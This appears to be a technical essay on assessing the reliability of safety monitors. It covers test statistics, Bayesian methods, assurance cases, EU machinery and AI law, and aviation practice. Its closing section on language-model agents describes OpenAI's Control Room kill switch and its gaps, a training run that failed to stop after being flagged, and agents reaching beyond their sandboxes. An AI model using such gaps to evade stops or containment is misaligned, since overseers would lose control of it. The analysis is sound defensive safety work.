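The truck's limit for missed demands is a PFD of 10⁻⁵, and demonstrating it takes about 300,000 demands without a miss. At 500 demands a year, one truck would need 600 years of service. Testing would take 14 months on a track where a dummy crosses the truck's path every two minutes, day and night. If the testers decide in advance to tolerate one miss, they need about 474,000 demands.

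*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This is not the probability that the system meets the limit, which also depends on what the assessor believed before the test.

### Representative, independent and unchanged

The test demands must resemble those in service. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a random test statistically valid if cases occur with the same probabilities as in operation and the testers can reliably judge each outcome. They consider such tests feasible for PFDs down to about 10⁻⁴. Testing the truck with only an upright dummy would not be valid, because the test would include no loads that overhang the scanner's beam.

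The demands must also be independent. If the testers run 3,000 demands as 30 sessions of 100 nearly identical crossings, they may have only 30 independent results, which support a PFD of 0.1 instead of 0.001.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered an assessor who is not quite certain of independence. They calculated the lowest confidence this assessor could justify in the claim that a monitor errs in at most 1% of its decisions. This confidence first grows with failure-free operation but eventually shrinks towards zero, because a very long run without errors might also come from a long spell of easy conditions. Testers in this position would do better to vary the conditions than to prolong the run.

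Finally, the system must stay the same while demands are being counted. A monitor's coverage can change when the learned driver does, so unless the monitor is sound for every action, the builder has to restart the count after each retraining. With a new version every four weeks, collecting 300,000 demands before the next update would take about 7,800 trucks.

### Ultra-high reliability

Some industries require much lower failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby repeat a derivation of the aviation figure for a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, a total of about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten failure conditions that could destroy it, and none of these should occur in the fleet's lifetime, each condition can occur at most about 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Demonstrating that rate through failure-free testing would take 3 billion hours, 300 times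 the fleet's total flying time.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that dependability requirements for software are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate.

A failure-free record proves little by itself. If an assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, then after *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of running another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one.

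Testing the parts separately does not get around the limit. Suppose two redundant programs each fail on one flight in 100,000. If they fail independently, both will fail on the same flight once in 10 billion flights. To confirm independence directly, testers would have to measure how often both fail together, and those joint failures are as rare as the event they wanted to rule out.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly for validation at SIL 4, though another part of the standard acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

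The truck's target is less extreme. A manufacturer with 600 trucks could collect the necessary 5.3 million hours in a year if none received new software. But the demands during that year would involve real workers, so the manufacturer needs other evidence before the trucks enter the warehouse.

### What simulation adds

A simulator can generate demands quickly and repeat the dangerous ones without putting anyone at risk. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion.

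Simulation is particularly useful for rare hazards. If one demand in 1,000 involves an overhanging load and the monitor misses 5% of these, the miss rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the truck's limit. Random testing would reveal only about one miss per 20,000 demands. With importance sampling, testers simulate the rare case far more often than it occurs, then scale the result by its actual frequency. In 2,000 simulated overhanging loads, they would see about 100 misses.

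The scaling depends on the figure of one in 1,000, which has to come from the warehouse. If the true share were three in 1,000, the miss rate would be three times as high. A simulator also cannot reveal errors caused by something it leaves out. Suppose its model of the laser is wrong for shiny stretch film, and film matters in one demand in 10,000. Millions of successful runs would then provide no evidence about those demands, and misses on them alone could raise the miss rate to ten times the truck's limit.

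### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to justify a stronger claim for a pair of channels than direct tests of the pair could support. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody considered it plausible to claim that such a program had no faults, so it had to achieve a PFD of 10⁻³ instead. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

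Multiplying the PFDs of two ordinary channels does not give the pair's PFD, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on one hard demand in ten and on no others. Each channel then has a PFD of 10⁻³, and the product is 10⁻⁶. But even if the channels fail independently on the hard demands, both fail on one hard demand in 100, so the pair's PFD is 10⁻⁴.

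Littlewood and Rushby therefore describe the second channel by the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Their argument has three steps:

1. The pair can fail on a demand only if the first channel fails and the second is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect second channel fails every time the first one does.
3. Whether the second channel contains a flaw is a fixed fact about its design. If the first channel's PFD is known, this fact does not change the chance that the first channel fails on the next demand.

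The pair's PFD is therefore at most *p*A × *p*B, where *p*A is the first channel's PFD and *p*B is the probability that the second is imperfect. Multiplying is now valid even if some demands are hard for both channels, because the second step already assumes that an imperfect second channel fails on every demand that defeats the first.

If channel A has a probability *p*A = 10⁻³ of failing on demand, and channel B has a probability *p*B = 10⁻² of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 10⁻⁵. Demonstrating *p*A takes about 3,000 failure-free demands, whereas demonstrating the 10⁻⁵ bound by testing the pair directly would take 300,000. The evidence for *p*B comes from channel B's simplicity, formal proof and failure-free tests. A single failure of channel B would refute the claim that it is perfect, and the channel would have to be replaced.

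An assessor does not know either probability exactly and may doubt both for the same reason, for instance that the developers of both channels may have relied on the same wrong requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability for such common causes and suggest 10⁻⁵, in line with the British practice of not accepting much lower claims for any system. With this addition, the PFD in the example is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would only reduce it to just above 10⁻⁵.

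The 10⁻² figure for imperfection is the weak point because it is a judgement about a type of probability that nobody had experience in assessing, as Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, relaxes the requirement from a perfect channel to a "quasi-perfect" one.

For a monitored controller, the bound is a rate equal to the controller's dangerous failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus an allowance for shared parts such as sensors. At 500 demands a year, the truck's learned driver fails dangerously 0.057 times per hour. Littlewood and Rushby regard probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ as credible. Even at 10⁻⁴, the bound is 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the operator's target. To meet the target at that probability, the learned driver would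 have to cause fewer than 50 demands a year. The argument has one advantage over a measured coverage, because a perfect monitor stays perfect after the driver is retrained.

### What a perfect monitor can still miss

A monitor can follow its rule correctly and still take the wrong action. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went through a series of stalls in 1997. An onboard monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and took it as a sign of a faulty data bus. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset the bus, and the primary instruments went blank for a while as the crew was trying to recover.

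That monitor had no flaw relative to its specification. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong concept for how well a rule detects the event it should detect, because the rule works better in some situations than in others. Engineers have to measure the reliability of that detection.

The truck's scanner would miss loads above its beam just as often even if evidence showed that the program comparing distances with a limit was perfect.

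### Conservative Bayesian inference

The formula for failure-free tests does not account for what engineers already know about a system. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify one. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation finds the worst result among all the distributions consistent with those statements.

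Zhao and colleagues applied this to autonomous vehicles. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The developers aim for a rate *ε* a hundred times lower, and before road testing an assessor has confidence *θ* that they have achieved it. In the worst case, the actual rate is either exactly *ε* or just above the rate *p* that the assessor wants to rule out. For small rates and no failures, the distance needed to reach confidence *c* is then about

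*n* ≈ ln[*c*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *c*)*θ*)] / (*p* − *ε*).

The last column below applies the same formula to the truck, again with a goal a hundred times better than the claim:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Fatality-free miles to match human drivers at 95% confidence | Demands to show one miss in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 519,000 |
| 50% | 273 million | 297,000 |
| 90% | 69 million | 75,000 |
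| Classical test, no prior | 275 million | 300,000 |

With a prior of 90%, the test is a quarter as long as the classical one, but most of the final confidence comes from the prior. Raising confidence from 90% to 95% changes the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, so the operating record only has to roughly double them. An assessor who began at 95% would need no test miles. The strength of the claim therefore depends on how well the prior is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on simple, conventionally verified safety subsystems and on how often similar systems with similar verification later proved free of faults.

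The method cannot support a claim of a fatality rate below the developers' goal, however long the record, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates. After one fatality, the assessor needs 3.88 billion miles to claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion if they had initially treated every rate as equally likely.

Zhao and colleagues also considered a new version of the vehicle after the old one had driven the 69 million miles. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. If the assessor is only 99% confident of this, the new version needs 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because 80% confidence that the new version is no worse is weaker than 90% confidence in the goal itself.

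Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, instead estimate how likely the next demands are to succeed. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the truck's monitor never misses, and the monitor has handled 3,000 demands. By their formula, the chance that it will also handle the next 500, one year's demands for one truck, is at least 99.4%. The yearly risk of at most 0.6% is close to the operator's target of one collision in 200 years, and showing this takes a hundredth of the demands that a classical test requires. For 100 trucks with the same monitor, the minimum chance that none has a miss in a year falls to about 92%.

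The worst case also depends on the question. Here it is a monitor that misses about one demand in 3,100. Such a monitor could easily have handled the first 3,000 demands without a miss, yet might miss one of the next 500. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assumption that is conservative for one claim can be dangerously optimistic for another.

### What the log records

Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper applies the method to a vehicle's safety monitor that makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log records only that an error occurred, the monitor needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions to restore the assessor's 95% confidence. If the log also records whether the error was a missed hazard or a needless intervention, the monitor could need up to about 10 trillion. An assessor who had only the cruder log and believed the calculation was cautious would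 underestimate this worst case by a factor of about 1,000.

The detailed log leads to a harsher result because each kind of error might be almost impossible in a good monitor, so its occurrence is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. The figure of 10 trillion assumes that even a good monitor makes each kind of error at least once in 10¹⁵ decisions. Without some minimum error rate, no further record could restore the guaranteed confidence.

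These figures are per decision, so they are not PFDs. The truck's monitor makes ten decisions a second but faces a demand only about once every 17 hours, or once in about 630,000 decisions. If each demand counted as a single decision, a monitor that never intervened would be right more than 99.999% of the time. Salako and Muhammad note that they have not linked their error rates to road accidents.

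### Fault injection

Testers can also create demands deliberately. In fault injection, they cause a fault in the learned controller or the hardware and observe whether the takeover works. On the truck, they might inject the following:

| Injected fault | What the test checks |
|---|---|
| The learned driver stops sending commands | Whether the fallback starts when a command is late |
| The learned driver requests full speed towards a pallet | The takeover rule and the total reaction time |
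| One of two relay contacts stays closed | Whether the other still cuts the power and the self-test finds the fault |
| The learned driver's computer overloads a shared data cable | Whether the scanner's messages still arrive on time |

A thousand fault-injection tests may take a few days, while a good controller might take years to make a thousand real errors. But 3,000 injected faults without a missed takeover support a PFD of 10⁻³ only for the mix of faults and situations that the testers chose.

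Real errors also tend to occur in difficult conditions. Suppose the warehouse is dusty 1% of the time, and the monitor misses 10% of demands in dust and none in clear air. If testers inject faults at random times, the monitor misses 0.1% of them. But if dust also confuses the learned driver's camera, so that half of its real errors occur in dust, the monitor misses 5% of real demands, fifty times the rate found in testing.

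Replaying the controller's actual errors avoids part of this problem because it preserves the mix of errors the controller makes. Terrosi and colleagues did this with recorded crashes in the driving simulator.

A real takeover is harder to judge afterwards, because braking changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to use the recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on their model of how other people would have moved.

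Fault injection gives its clearest results when the conclusion does not depend on how often each fault occurs. If one injected fault delays the brake by 0.2 seconds, the loaded truck needs 3.0 metres to stop instead of 2.6, and the builder has to enlarge the zone or remove the delay, even if that fault is rare.

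## Certification practice and regulation

A rating is verified only when someone independent of the designers has checked the failure-rate calculation, the proof and the test record. IEC 61508 calls this check a functional safety assessment. The National Academies divide it into eight steps, from hazard analysis through design and testing to maintenance and documentation. The early steps matter as much as the later ones, because an assessor who checked only the truck's PFH would not notice that the designers had forgotten about overhanging loads.

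IEC 61508 requires assessors to be more independent at higher safety integrity levels. At SIL 1, a colleague who did not work on the design may assess it, while at SIL 4 the assessor must come from a separate organisation. At SIL 2, the truck's level, a colleague may still assess a familiar design, such as a scanner that cuts power to a brake. If the design is complex or novel, such as a network that classifies camera images as reliable or unreliable, the assessor must come from a separate department.

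The National Academies note that developers always need evidence of compliance, but only some industries and jurisdictions demand formal certification. Makers of scanners and safety controllers usually get a certificate anyway, because their customers would otherwise have to repeat the compliance assessment for every machine.

### An assurance case for the truck

An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument that links the evidence to the claim. Without one, the assessor has a proof, a hardware calculation and a pile of test reports, and has to guess how they fit together. The top claim for the truck is that it hits somebody at most once in 200 years of operation, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. A short case for it needs five supporting claims:

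| | Claim | Evidence | Does it depend on the learned driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the scanner detects an obstacle and every part works, the truck stops in time | Proof of the takeover rule; braking tests with a full load on a damp floor | Only if nothing else limits the truck's speed |
| 2 | The parts fail dangerously at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour | Hardware calculation; yearly tests | Slightly, because frequent stops wear out the contacts |
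| 3 | The learned driver cannot alter, delay or bypass the shutdown layer | Wiring plans; fault injection | No, if the separation is sound |
| 4 | At most 500 demands a year reach the shutdown layer | Records from trials | **Yes** |
| 5 | The monitor misses at most one of these demands in 136,000 | Tests on a track; simulated overhanging loads; operating records | **Yes** |

The number in claim 5 follows from the others. Of the permitted 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, broken parts use up 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which leaves 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ for missed hazards. Dividing this by 0.057 demands per hour gives about 7.4 × 10⁻⁶, or one miss in 136,000 demands. (The earlier limit of one in 100,000 assumed that the hardware never fails.)

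Retraining can invalidate claims 4 and 5. If a new version of the learned driver caused 1,000 demands a year, the monitor would be allowed to miss at most one in 272,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 813,000 demands without a failure, instead of 406,000. Even if the number of demands stayed the same, more of them might involve loads that the scanner cannot detect.

Claim 5 is also the hardest to support, so the builder may prefer to rewrite it. The warehouse could ban loads that overhang the beam and, at the end of each aisle, install a frame that a badly stacked pallet would hit. The claim would then depend mostly on how often staff break the rule, which an auditor can count, and much less on the network's typical errors. However, a new version of the network that took different routes could still encounter more of the remaining bad loads.

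### What a certificate covers

A certificate specifies a product, a version, a function and a level, and it refers to a manual that sets conditions of use. For a safety laser scanner, the function is to detect an object in a configured zone and switch off an output within a stated time. The conditions include mounting height, temperature and the smallest object the scanner can detect. Most scanners on the market are certified to SIL 2 for this function, which is below the SIL 3 capability assumed for the truck but would still meet the truck's target.

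Such a certificate does not cover the learned driver. The scanner's maker does not know what will drive the truck, and the certificate would be just as valid if a person drove it. A builder can therefore buy a rated scanner for a machine with an unrated controller. For the same reason, the certificate cannot support claims 4 and 5.

With other products the boundary is easier to misread:

| Rated item | Where the learned part is | What the truck's builder still has to show |
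|---|---|---|
| Scanner with conventional software | Outside | The zone is deep enough, and few demands involve objects it cannot detect |
| Safety computer for robots or vehicles | A network may run on it, but the rating does not cover the network's answers | Either no safety function uses those answers, or separate evidence supports them |
| Learned detector of people | Inside | The warehouse is similar to the conditions of the tests, and the detector is still the assessed version |
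| The truck's complete stop function | Outside, but the argument contains assumptions about it | The learned driver still meets those assumptions |

A safety computer's rating covers features such as the processor's self-tests and perhaps its operating system. A network running on that computer can still fail to detect a worker when the computer itself is working correctly.

Somebody also has to ensure that the conditions of use hold. The National Academies describe an ideal machine that detects when it is outside the conditions it was designed for and will not operate there. They warn that if this detector relies on machine learning, it will make errors too. A condition such as "dry floors only" therefore provides little assurance if the only check is a neural network that detects reflections. An assessor could instead examine a moisture sensor with a known failure rate, or a procedure in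 which a supervisor closes the aisle after cleaning.

### The Machinery Regulation

European Union law specifies who must carry out some of these assessments. The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe. The regulation covers the warehouse truck but not aircraft, trains or ships, nor road vehicles that already need EU type approval.

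Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists the categories in Part A of Annex I, which a third party must assess. Most are mechanical, such as vehicle servicing lifts, but one consists of safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Another covers machines with such systems built in.

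The learned driver falls outside these categories as long as it performs no safety function. The truck's scanner and safety controller are in Part B, which includes logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people. Part B does not always require third-party assessment. The learned monitor that stops the truck at the yellow line could fall under Part A if the builder added it. The legal boundary is close to the one ISO/IEC draws between AI inside a safety function and AI that only creates demands on it.

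The European Union explains in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, that it treats such systems more strictly because they depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected, which might make harm more likely and more severe. A machine does not need another third-party assessment just because it contains a separately sold safety component that a third party has already assessed.

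Built-in systems need third-party assessment "in respect only of those systems", according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). A third party might therefore examine the truck's learned monitor without the learned driver. That saves work, but Terrosi and colleagues found in their simulator that a monitor's coverage depends on the driver's errors. The manufacturer has to account for this dependence, because the risk assessment must include interactions between components.

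### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

Most networks in machines stop learning before sale. It is unclear whether the strict rule covers them:

- Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does. A trained model evolved during training, and the results of that evolution appear in operation, so most components based on machine learning will probably have to meet the stricter requirements.
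- Mondo Macchina's *Agricultural machinery the novelties of EU regulation*, an article in a trade magazine, gives the opposite reading. AI systems belong in Part A only if they continue to learn and change their behaviour after reaching the market.
- The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* takes the wording to capture AI-based safety systems in general and does not distinguish frozen networks.

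The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" supports Mondo Macchina's reading, since a network with fixed weights does not evolve by itself. The recitals can be read either way. They exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network meets the first condition but arguably not the second, because nobody programmed its behaviour. The reasons for the rule, especially opacity and dependence on data, apply to a frozen network as much as to one that keeps learning.

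Intertek sells assessments, so the broad reading is also good for its business. That reading is still safer for a manufacturer, because an unnecessary assessment wastes some money and time, while a manufacturer that skips a compulsory one may have to withdraw the truck from sale.

### Requirements for the controller and the monitor

Annex III of the Regulation contains the safety requirements, several of which are directly relevant to a monitored controller. One is that errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations. No builder can show this for the learned driver alone, so adding a monitor is the obvious way to comply. Another is that a control system with self-evolving behaviour and varying autonomy must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. On the truck, a conventional monitor could enforce that limit by checking position and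 speed.

The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function during the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazard, even during a learning phase. Neither the learned driver nor a technician who wants fewer false stops may therefore shrink the scanner's zone. A learned monitor that raised its own alarm threshold to reduce spurious trips could break the same rule.

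The law also requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. This is a problem for designs such as Perception Simplex, which let information from a learned component cancel an intervention. Perception Simplex is for cars, which the law does not cover, but the same rule would be hard to justify in a warehouse truck.

Where the requirements for self-evolving behaviour apply, software-based safety systems must also record data about their safety decisions and keep it available for a year. These logs would help with claim 5 of the assurance case, but the evidence has to come from a fleet, because a single truck with 500 demands a year would need about 800 years to log 406,000 of them.

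None of these requirements specifies a SIL. Manufacturers normally get such figures from technical standards, and a machine that meets a standard listed for this purpose in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the law. But EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no such machinery standard dealing with AI was available yet. The builder of a learned monitor therefore has to convince the third party without an agreed figure for acceptable misses.

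### Retraining after the sale

How regulators treat a retrained network depends mainly on whether the manufacturer planned the update. The European Union expects the original risk assessment to cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees. An unplanned change counts as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and if the machine then needs significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment and takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

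If a warehouse operator retrained the truck's learned driver on its own recordings without involving the manufacturer, and the new version approached corners so fast that the truck needed a second scanner, the change would be a substantial modification. The operator would then take on the manufacturer's responsibilities for the truck. It would not have to retest other machines in the same installation that the change did not affect.

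If the manufacturer planned monthly retraining from the start, the rule on substantial modification may never apply, even though the manufacturer may not know which errors each update will introduce. The manufacturer could set limits for all future versions in the first risk assessment, such as a top speed of 2 metres per second, at most 500 demands a year, and no new failures on a fixed set of recorded encounters. A version outside any of these limits would need a fresh assessment.

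The definition also relies on somebody noticing that the risk has increased. After the retraining with more images of people, for instance, a manufacturer who looked only at the number of demands would report a large improvement and would not consider a new assessment.

Changes to a monitor get closer scrutiny than changes to a driver. The machine must log every version of safety software uploaded after the sale and keep each entry available for five years. If a third party approved the type of a learned monitor, the manufacturer must also tell that party about changes that could affect compliance. Retraining the yellow-line monitor would normally be such a change, even if it was meant only to reduce false stops.

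### Machinery and the AI Act

Until 27 July 2026, a learned safety component in a machine was due to fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force that day, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an independent commentary, explains that only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to such machines.

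The requirements are to return through the Machinery Regulation, to which the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, compliance with the standards listed under the AI Act will count as evidence of meeting these requirements.

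While the law was still before parliament, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, published *AI Omnibus deal*, which urged lawmakers to reject what it called a rollback of safeguards. Its objections included the move of machinery. EUROGIP understands the stated aim as reorganising the obligations, not removing them, but adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

If the Commission meets its deadline, the rules for machinery will start no later than the AI Act's own rules for AI in regulated products, which start on 2 August 2028, but their content is still undecided. For a builder who retrains every few weeks, the requirements for monitoring after sale will matter most. Requiring only a record of accidents would add little to current practice, whereas requiring manufacturers to track demands and missed hazards for each version would cover the two weakest claims in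 the truck's assurance case.

The assessors' expertise is also an open question. The Omnibus introduces a list of codes that assessment bodies use to state which kinds of AI they are competent to examine, including one for systems that process images and video. The list has no product code for machinery, which used to be the first entry in Section A, so the product codes start with the second entry. Bodies that assess learned monitors on machines will therefore qualify under machinery law, where AI is a newer subject.

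### Road vehicles

The Machinery Regulation would not cover a truck with the same learned driver on a public road. For automated vehicles, the best-known standard built around the assurance case is UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL. According to the National Academies, it calls for a detailed and evolving set of safety cases that document design decisions, risk assessments, tests and protective measures. Evidence and logical reasoning must support every claim. The third edition of UL 4600, from 2023, added autonomous trucking.

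UL 4600 sets no required failure rate. A developer may base the safety case on a monitor rated ASIL D, a long driving record, or both, and the assessor judges whether the argument is complete and convincing. This flexibility suits a technology with no single agreed kind of evidence, but two vehicles can each have a complete safety case even if one is much safer than the other.

The safety case is meant to evolve, so it can accommodate an update. The developer has to find every claim whose evidence came from the old version and support it again. For the truck, these would be claims 4 and 5, while the proof and the hardware calculation could stay. The work is manageable only if the case records which version produced each piece of evidence.

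Frequent updates may be unavoidable because roads are what the National Academies call an open world, where a vehicle will meet new kinds of object even within the conditions it was designed for. Developers then have to collect data on the new object, retrain the perception software and adjust the planning. A certificate that applied only to one frozen version would discourage these corrections.

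### Aircraft

Aviation starts with frozen models, whose training ends before the system enters service. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by experts from aviation, rail and the car industry, covers only supervised models of this kind and describes this restriction as a reasonable first step towards certification. Under this approach, a retrained network is a new version that needs its own evidence, however small the change.

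Delseny and colleagues analyse seven challenges: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality, explainability, robustness and verifiability. They discuss the system around the network only under resilience, which is where a monitor would belong. The other six challenges concern the learned component itself. A builder who relies on runtime assurance hopes to avoid most of the work on those six, but the conditions that Fenn and colleagues found in aviation practice still require at least DAL C for the learned function.

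Some members of the group also joined WG-114, a working group of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. WG-114 and its American counterpart at SAE International work jointly on a process standard for aviation products that use machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It governs how developers specify, train and verify the component. Following it would be evidence of systematic capability in the sense used earlier, but would not measure how often the component fails.

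The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has published proposals that sort AI applications by how much they take over from people, from assistance through human-AI teamwork to advanced automation. The Omnibus adds a paragraph to seven articles of the civil aviation regulation, requiring the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components. Existing aviation authorities, not the AI Act's, keep control of certification, so an airline that wanted to install a retrained network would still have to satisfy them first.

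## Monitors and stop mechanisms for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task by choosing one action after another. Suppose such an agent replaced the truck's learned driver and turned the instruction "take pallet 14 to dock 3" into steering and speed commands. The scanner, safety controller and brake would keep their ratings, because the ratings do not depend on which program drives the truck. Wan and colleagues say their guarantee covers language-model planners, provided the agent cannot bypass the monitor. The builder would have to measure the demand rate again, as after any change of driver.

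The same agent could also work in the warehouse office, where it updates stock records, pays suppliers and writes code. A rating needs five things in either job:

| What a rating needs | Agent driving the truck | Agent working on computers |
|---|---|---|
| A defined hazard | The truck hits a person | Many kinds of harm, some of which depend on what a text means |
| A safe state | Standstill with the brake closed | No further output, but earlier actions remain |
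| A demand rate | Demands per hour, from trials | Depends on the task, the tools and the length of the run |
| An actuator path the agent cannot influence | A private cable from scanner to brake | Usually more software |
| A known failure rate | A PFH from data on the parts | Error rates on particular collections of text |

### Hazards, safe states and demands

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's use of classifiers that examine a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

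An engineer could turn part of that list into a safety function, such as "cut the connection when a job contacts an address that is not on its list". Unauthorised access is harder to define. Deleting a folder may be routine for one user and a disaster for another, and the two cases may differ only in the instructions each user gave.

Withholding requests from a language model stops it from acting, but does not guarantee a safe state. Stopping the office agent halfway through an update could leave the stock records inconsistent, and would not reverse a payment already made. Similarly, stopping the artificial pancreas does not remove insulin it has already delivered. A monitor would therefore have to hold each payment until the check was complete.

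Demands are also hard to count. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities for unwanted actions. During limited internal use, one such model failed in ways the existing tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access to it. A demand rate measured on ten-minute tasks may therefore not apply to a week-long task, and the list of hazards may also be incomplete.

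### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can stop any job on its research computers. Every job has an identification number, which the inference engines (the servers that run the models) check with Control Room before they produce any output. Once a person or a monitoring system has stopped a job, the engines refuse its requests. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers change their job code all the time, while the engines have fewer and more uniform paths through their code.

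This is good safety design by the standards applied to the truck. A stop command works without the cooperation of the job's own code, and if Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests, just as springs apply the truck's brake when the power fails.

The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the engines briefly store recent permissions. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that this period begins only when Control Room receives the instruction. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and to pause the activity if staff could not show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. If those targets still apply, the process from concern to stop may take just over an hour, with Control Room accounting for about 1% of that time.

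An incident in September shows why the steps after detection matter. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a training run and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. In functional safety terms, the shutdown layer failed on demand even though detection worked.

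Control Room's own function is narrow enough to test. If a test job started every five minutes for Control Room to stop, 3,000 tests would take about ten days. If Control Room stopped every job, the tests would support a PFD of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence, provided the jobs resembled real ones and nobody changed the software. An assessor would also want evidence about how OpenAI developed the engines and the service. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not disclosed independent performance results, the number of jobs stopped or the number of false alerts. The published accounts of Control Room mention no integrity level.

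The stop also leaves the job's code running after the engines refuse its requests, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). If the agent had already started a script that copies files, the script could presumably finish. A complete stop would have to cut the job's network connection and halt its processes too.

### Isolation as an assumption

Agents reached outside systems during tests in 2026. Developers had assumed the agents were isolated and had not treated that isolation as a safety function with a rating. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now advises against relying on sandboxing (running a model's code in a closed-off environment) as the only protection. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, adds other protections such as monitoring, and has its strongest models search for gaps in the containment.

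As with the two relays, a common cause can defeat several layers at once. A stolen administrator account, for example, might disable all of them. The search for gaps can find such causes, but it does not measure how often they occur. A capable agent that looks for gaps is also more like an attacker than like a worn relay, because the failures it causes are not random.

### Monitors of model text

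Many hazards on computers appear first in the text a model writes, so a text monitor often has to issue the stop instruction. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a simple monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. While a language model writes, a second model, the verifier, repeatedly scores how likely the text so far is to be safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold.

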